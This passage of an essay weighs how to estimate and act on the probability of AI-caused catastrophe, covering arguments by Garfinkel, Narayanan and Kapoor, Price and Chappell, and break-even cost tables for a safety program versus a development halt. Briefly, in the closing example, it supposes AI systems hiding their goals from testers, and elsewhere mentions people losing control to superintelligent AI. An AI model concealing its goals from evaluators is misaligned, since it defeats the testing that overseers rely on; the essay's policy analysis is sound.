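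It can also be rational to expect your worry to rise for a while. Suppose you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, which would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you. Your risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. You will probably see no sign and raise your estimate to 10%, but you will still probably survive. Someone who thinks powerful AI is likely to arrive and likely to be safe is in a similar position, and should expect their worry to rise modestly before it falls. If seeing no sign made you jump from 8% to 50%, your original 8% was wrong.

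### Why poorly understood risks look large

Ben Garfinkel argues in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* that AI could be near the top of people's list of dangers mainly because it is hard to study. When someone first hears about a plausible threat to human survival, it can be reasonable to give a 10% chance that it is a major danger, even though further study will probably show that it isn't. For example, many serious people in the 1960s and 1970s feared that overpopulation would soon cause a global disaster, but the fear faded as evidence came in.

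Researchers can learn a lot about climate change from tested models and the effects of past temperature changes. Those who study misaligned AI have had to rely much more on abstract arguments, loose analogies and AI systems that may differ greatly from future ones. Even if AI is safe, they may be unable to show that it is, which would leave their estimate at 10% while their estimates for other threats fall.

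Garfinkel compares this to two slot machines, each with a 10% chance of being a kind that always pays. One has a model number, so a player can call the manufacturer and will probably learn that it never pays. The other has no markings. A player who learns this about the first machine should prefer the unmarked one, even though the two looked equally good before the call. In the same way, it can be rational to worry most about a risk that we understand less well than the others.

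This is compatible with Carlsmith's rule. Suppose study has a 90% chance of clearing the unmarked machine by showing that it never pays, and a 10% chance of showing that it always pays. The average probability of a payout is still 10%. The player can't act as if they already had the likely good result, and neither can people who expect AI to turn out to be safe.

The argument depends heavily on the 10%. One commenter on the essay guessed that about 99 in 100 threats that initially seem plausible would fall to 1% on closer study. Even if the remaining one were certain to kill everyone, the starting credence should then be only 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 100%, or about 2%. Another commenter thought AI deserves a much higher starting figure, perhaps 50% if people build something more powerful than themselves. Past scares can't easily settle this, because if one about extinction had come true, nobody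 would be left to count it.

A danger's rank by estimated probability therefore depends partly on how little people know about it. That is a good reason to fund research on AI risk, but not to lower the estimate.

### The case against using the numbers in policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore these estimates. They don't object to forecasting as research, or to companies using forecasts privately. But they think a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people reasons they could be expected to accept. If it stops developers from publishing open AI models, it hurts everyone who would have used them, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a forecaster's hunch justifies that.

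They consider past cases, theory and the forecaster's own record as possible justifications, and find that none works for AI extinction. To illustrate theory, they cite a story in which Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. He can be that precise because he has worked out that the man is looking for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon. Nobody understands how AI might cause extinction nearly that well.

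Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record wouldn't help either, because someone could exaggerate every tiny risk and still have an excellent record. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that if the events' probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart with the logarithmic rule and a trillion with the Brier score.

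Their example makes the test harder than it has to be, because the two forecasters answer different questions and only one event in 100 is rare enough to matter. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough with the logarithmic rule. Collecting that many would take a lot of work, but it could be done. The stronger part of the objection is that we still wouldn't know whether someone who is good at forecasting rare floods or coups is also good at forecasting AI extinction.

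Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because of selection and social pressure. They add that the logarithmic scoring rule penalizes a forecast that is much too low far more than one that is too high, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to report something near the top of their range. In a footnote, however, they explain that the rule rewards reporting the mean of the range, and the mean is the right figure for weighing costs and benefits. They say there are also reasons to expect underestimates, but leave them out because they think the burden of proof is on people who want to restrict freedom.

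They advise choosing policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase existential risk. One reader of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it, and that a good policy should also make sense if the risk is high.

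### Who has to prove their case

The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many patients for heart attacks they aren't having, because missing a real one is so harmful. A criminal court lets some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is so bad.

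Price wants society to respond to AI risk like an emergency room, while Narayanan and Kapoor want it to respond more like a court. The right comparison depends on what the government plans to do. Paying for research or better monitoring of AI systems is like running an extra test on a patient. Stopping everyone from developing AI is closer to convicting a defendant, so it should require stronger evidence.

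In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, Richard Yetter Chappell, also a philosopher, makes a deliberately minimal case for acting. He argues that people will probably build superintelligent AI eventually, and that nobody can reasonably give it less than a 1% chance of arriving within five years. Nobody can be confident that humanity would survive it for long, or that people wouldn't gradually lose control of their future even if progress were slower. He concludes that a 1% chance, within a decade, of a technology that humanity might not survive is a credible near-term risk that warrants urgent research and precautions.

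In *X-Risk Agnosticism*, Chappell suggests that spending something on reducing the risk of global catastrophe is clearly worthwhile unless people can rule out such a catastrophe with extreme confidence, perhaps to below one in a million. People who don't know the probability can't rule it out that confidently, so the argument doesn't depend on an estimate of the probability of extinction.

A critic in the comments replied that the chance of superintelligence arriving in any given decade is far below 1%, because current AI can't assess its own abilities and efficiently learn the ones it lacks. The critic compared today's excitement with that of 1843, when Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's planned computer could do. It took another century to build a general-purpose electronic computer. Chappell answered that Lovelace's generation should also have allowed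 for a real chance of rapid progress, even if they thought a long delay much more likely. The critic's timing argument became much harder to defend in November 2026, when Lifland and his colleagues moved their forecasts forward and wrote that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

The critic's stronger objection is that safety research and regulation may do little to reduce the risk, even if it is real. Chappell's argument shows that the problem deserves attention, but a government still needs some idea of how much a particular measure would help.

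### When tiny chances of vast harm justify anything

Multiplying a small probability by an enormous loss can produce strange advice. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal hell outweighs any earthly sacrifice. If the loss from extinction also includes everyone who might have lived later, almost any probability above zero could make preventing extinction everyone's top priority.

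In reply to the version in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward for your wallet, Chappell argues that a bigger promise is less likely to be true, so it needn't make the offer any better. He thinks the stakes of extinction are much more credible than the stranger's promises. That is a judgment about the evidence, and people who don't share it won't accept his answer.

A simpler safeguard is to count only people alive today. Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill 800 million people, and value each death at $1 million for illustration. The loss would be $800 trillion, so at a probability of one in a billion the expected loss is $800,000, which would justify little spending. But if extinction would also prevent ten quadrillion future lives, each valued at the same $1 million, a $50 billion measure that cut the risk by a tenth would be worth buying at a probability of 1 in 20 billion.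 Nobody can distinguish that probability from zero, so counting future lives this way would justify almost any measure.

### Break-even probabilities

With the loss limited to $800 trillion, a government can work out how likely a catastrophe has to be before a measure is worth its cost. If the measure costs C and cuts the risk by a fraction f, it pays when the probability is above:

C ÷ (f × $800 trillion)

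A $50 billion program that cuts the risk by a tenth breaks even if the probability of catastrophe without it is $50 billion ÷ $80 trillion, or about 0.06%. A halt to AI development that costs $20 trillion and halves the risk breaks even if the probability without the halt is $20 trillion ÷ $400 trillion, or 5%. The table compares the two measures using estimates of the probability of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity.

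| Estimate | Probability | Value of cutting the risk by a tenth | Value of halving the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in 2022, by 2030 | 0.01% | $8 billion | $40 billion |
| Expert panel, by 2030 | 0.3% | $240 billion | $1.2 trillion |
| Expert panel, by 2050 | 2% | $1.6 trillion | $8 trillion |
| Expert panel, by 2100 | 5% | $4 trillion | $20 trillion |
| AI experts in 2022, by 2100 | 12% | $9.6 trillion | $48 trillion |

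The $50 billion program is worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.06%. Every estimate except the superforecasters' figure for 2030 is above that, and the same superforecasters gave 2.13% by 2100. In Chappell's argument, a 1% chance of superintelligence and a 10% chance that it causes such a catastrophe give 0.1%, which is also enough. The skeptics and the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration could also agree on the program, since they gave 0.12% and 20% for existential catastrophe by 2100. Someone whose credence covers that whole range doesn't have to narrow it before deciding.

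The halt, by contrast, is worth four times its cost at 20% and about a fortieth of its cost at 0.12%. The deadline matters as much as the choice of expert, because on the panel's own figures the halt is not worth its cost if its benefits end in 2050 and only just breaks even if they last until 2100. A pause that moved the danger from 2035 to 2045 would do little to reduce the risk by either date.

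The value put on each death matters too. The Delphi study's definition of catastrophic harm implied $100,000 per death and the Automated AI Risk Outlook uses $2.2 million, while US agencies have used more than $10 million for US citizens.

| Value per death | Break-even for the $50 billion program | Break-even for the $20 trillion halt |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0.6% | 50% |
| $1 million | 0.06% | 5% |
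| $2.2 million | 0.03% | 2.3% |
| $10 million | 0.006% | 0.5% |

Nobody knows how much either measure would reduce the risk. If the $50 billion program cut it by only a hundredth, its threshold would rise to 0.6%. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions would make a catastrophe more likely, the halt isn't justified at any probability. A program with other benefits, the kind they recommend, is justified at a lower probability of catastrophe. If better security also prevented $30 billion of ordinary cybercrime, the $50 billion program would break even at 0.025%, and if it prevented $50 billion, the program would pay for itself even if the risk were zero.

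The strength of the evidence matters most for expensive decisions like the halt. Suppose a minister thinks the probability of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1% or 15%, depending on whether AI systems can hide their goals from testers. Her average is 8%, which gives the halt an expected net benefit of $12 trillion. If researchers could first tell her which figure is right, she would order the halt only at 15%, where its net benefit is $40 trillion, and the expected net benefit would rise to $20 trillion. Their research is therefore worth up to $8 trillion, provided she gets the answer in time to act on it. The same research would be worth almost nothing if her 8% already rested on solid evidence.
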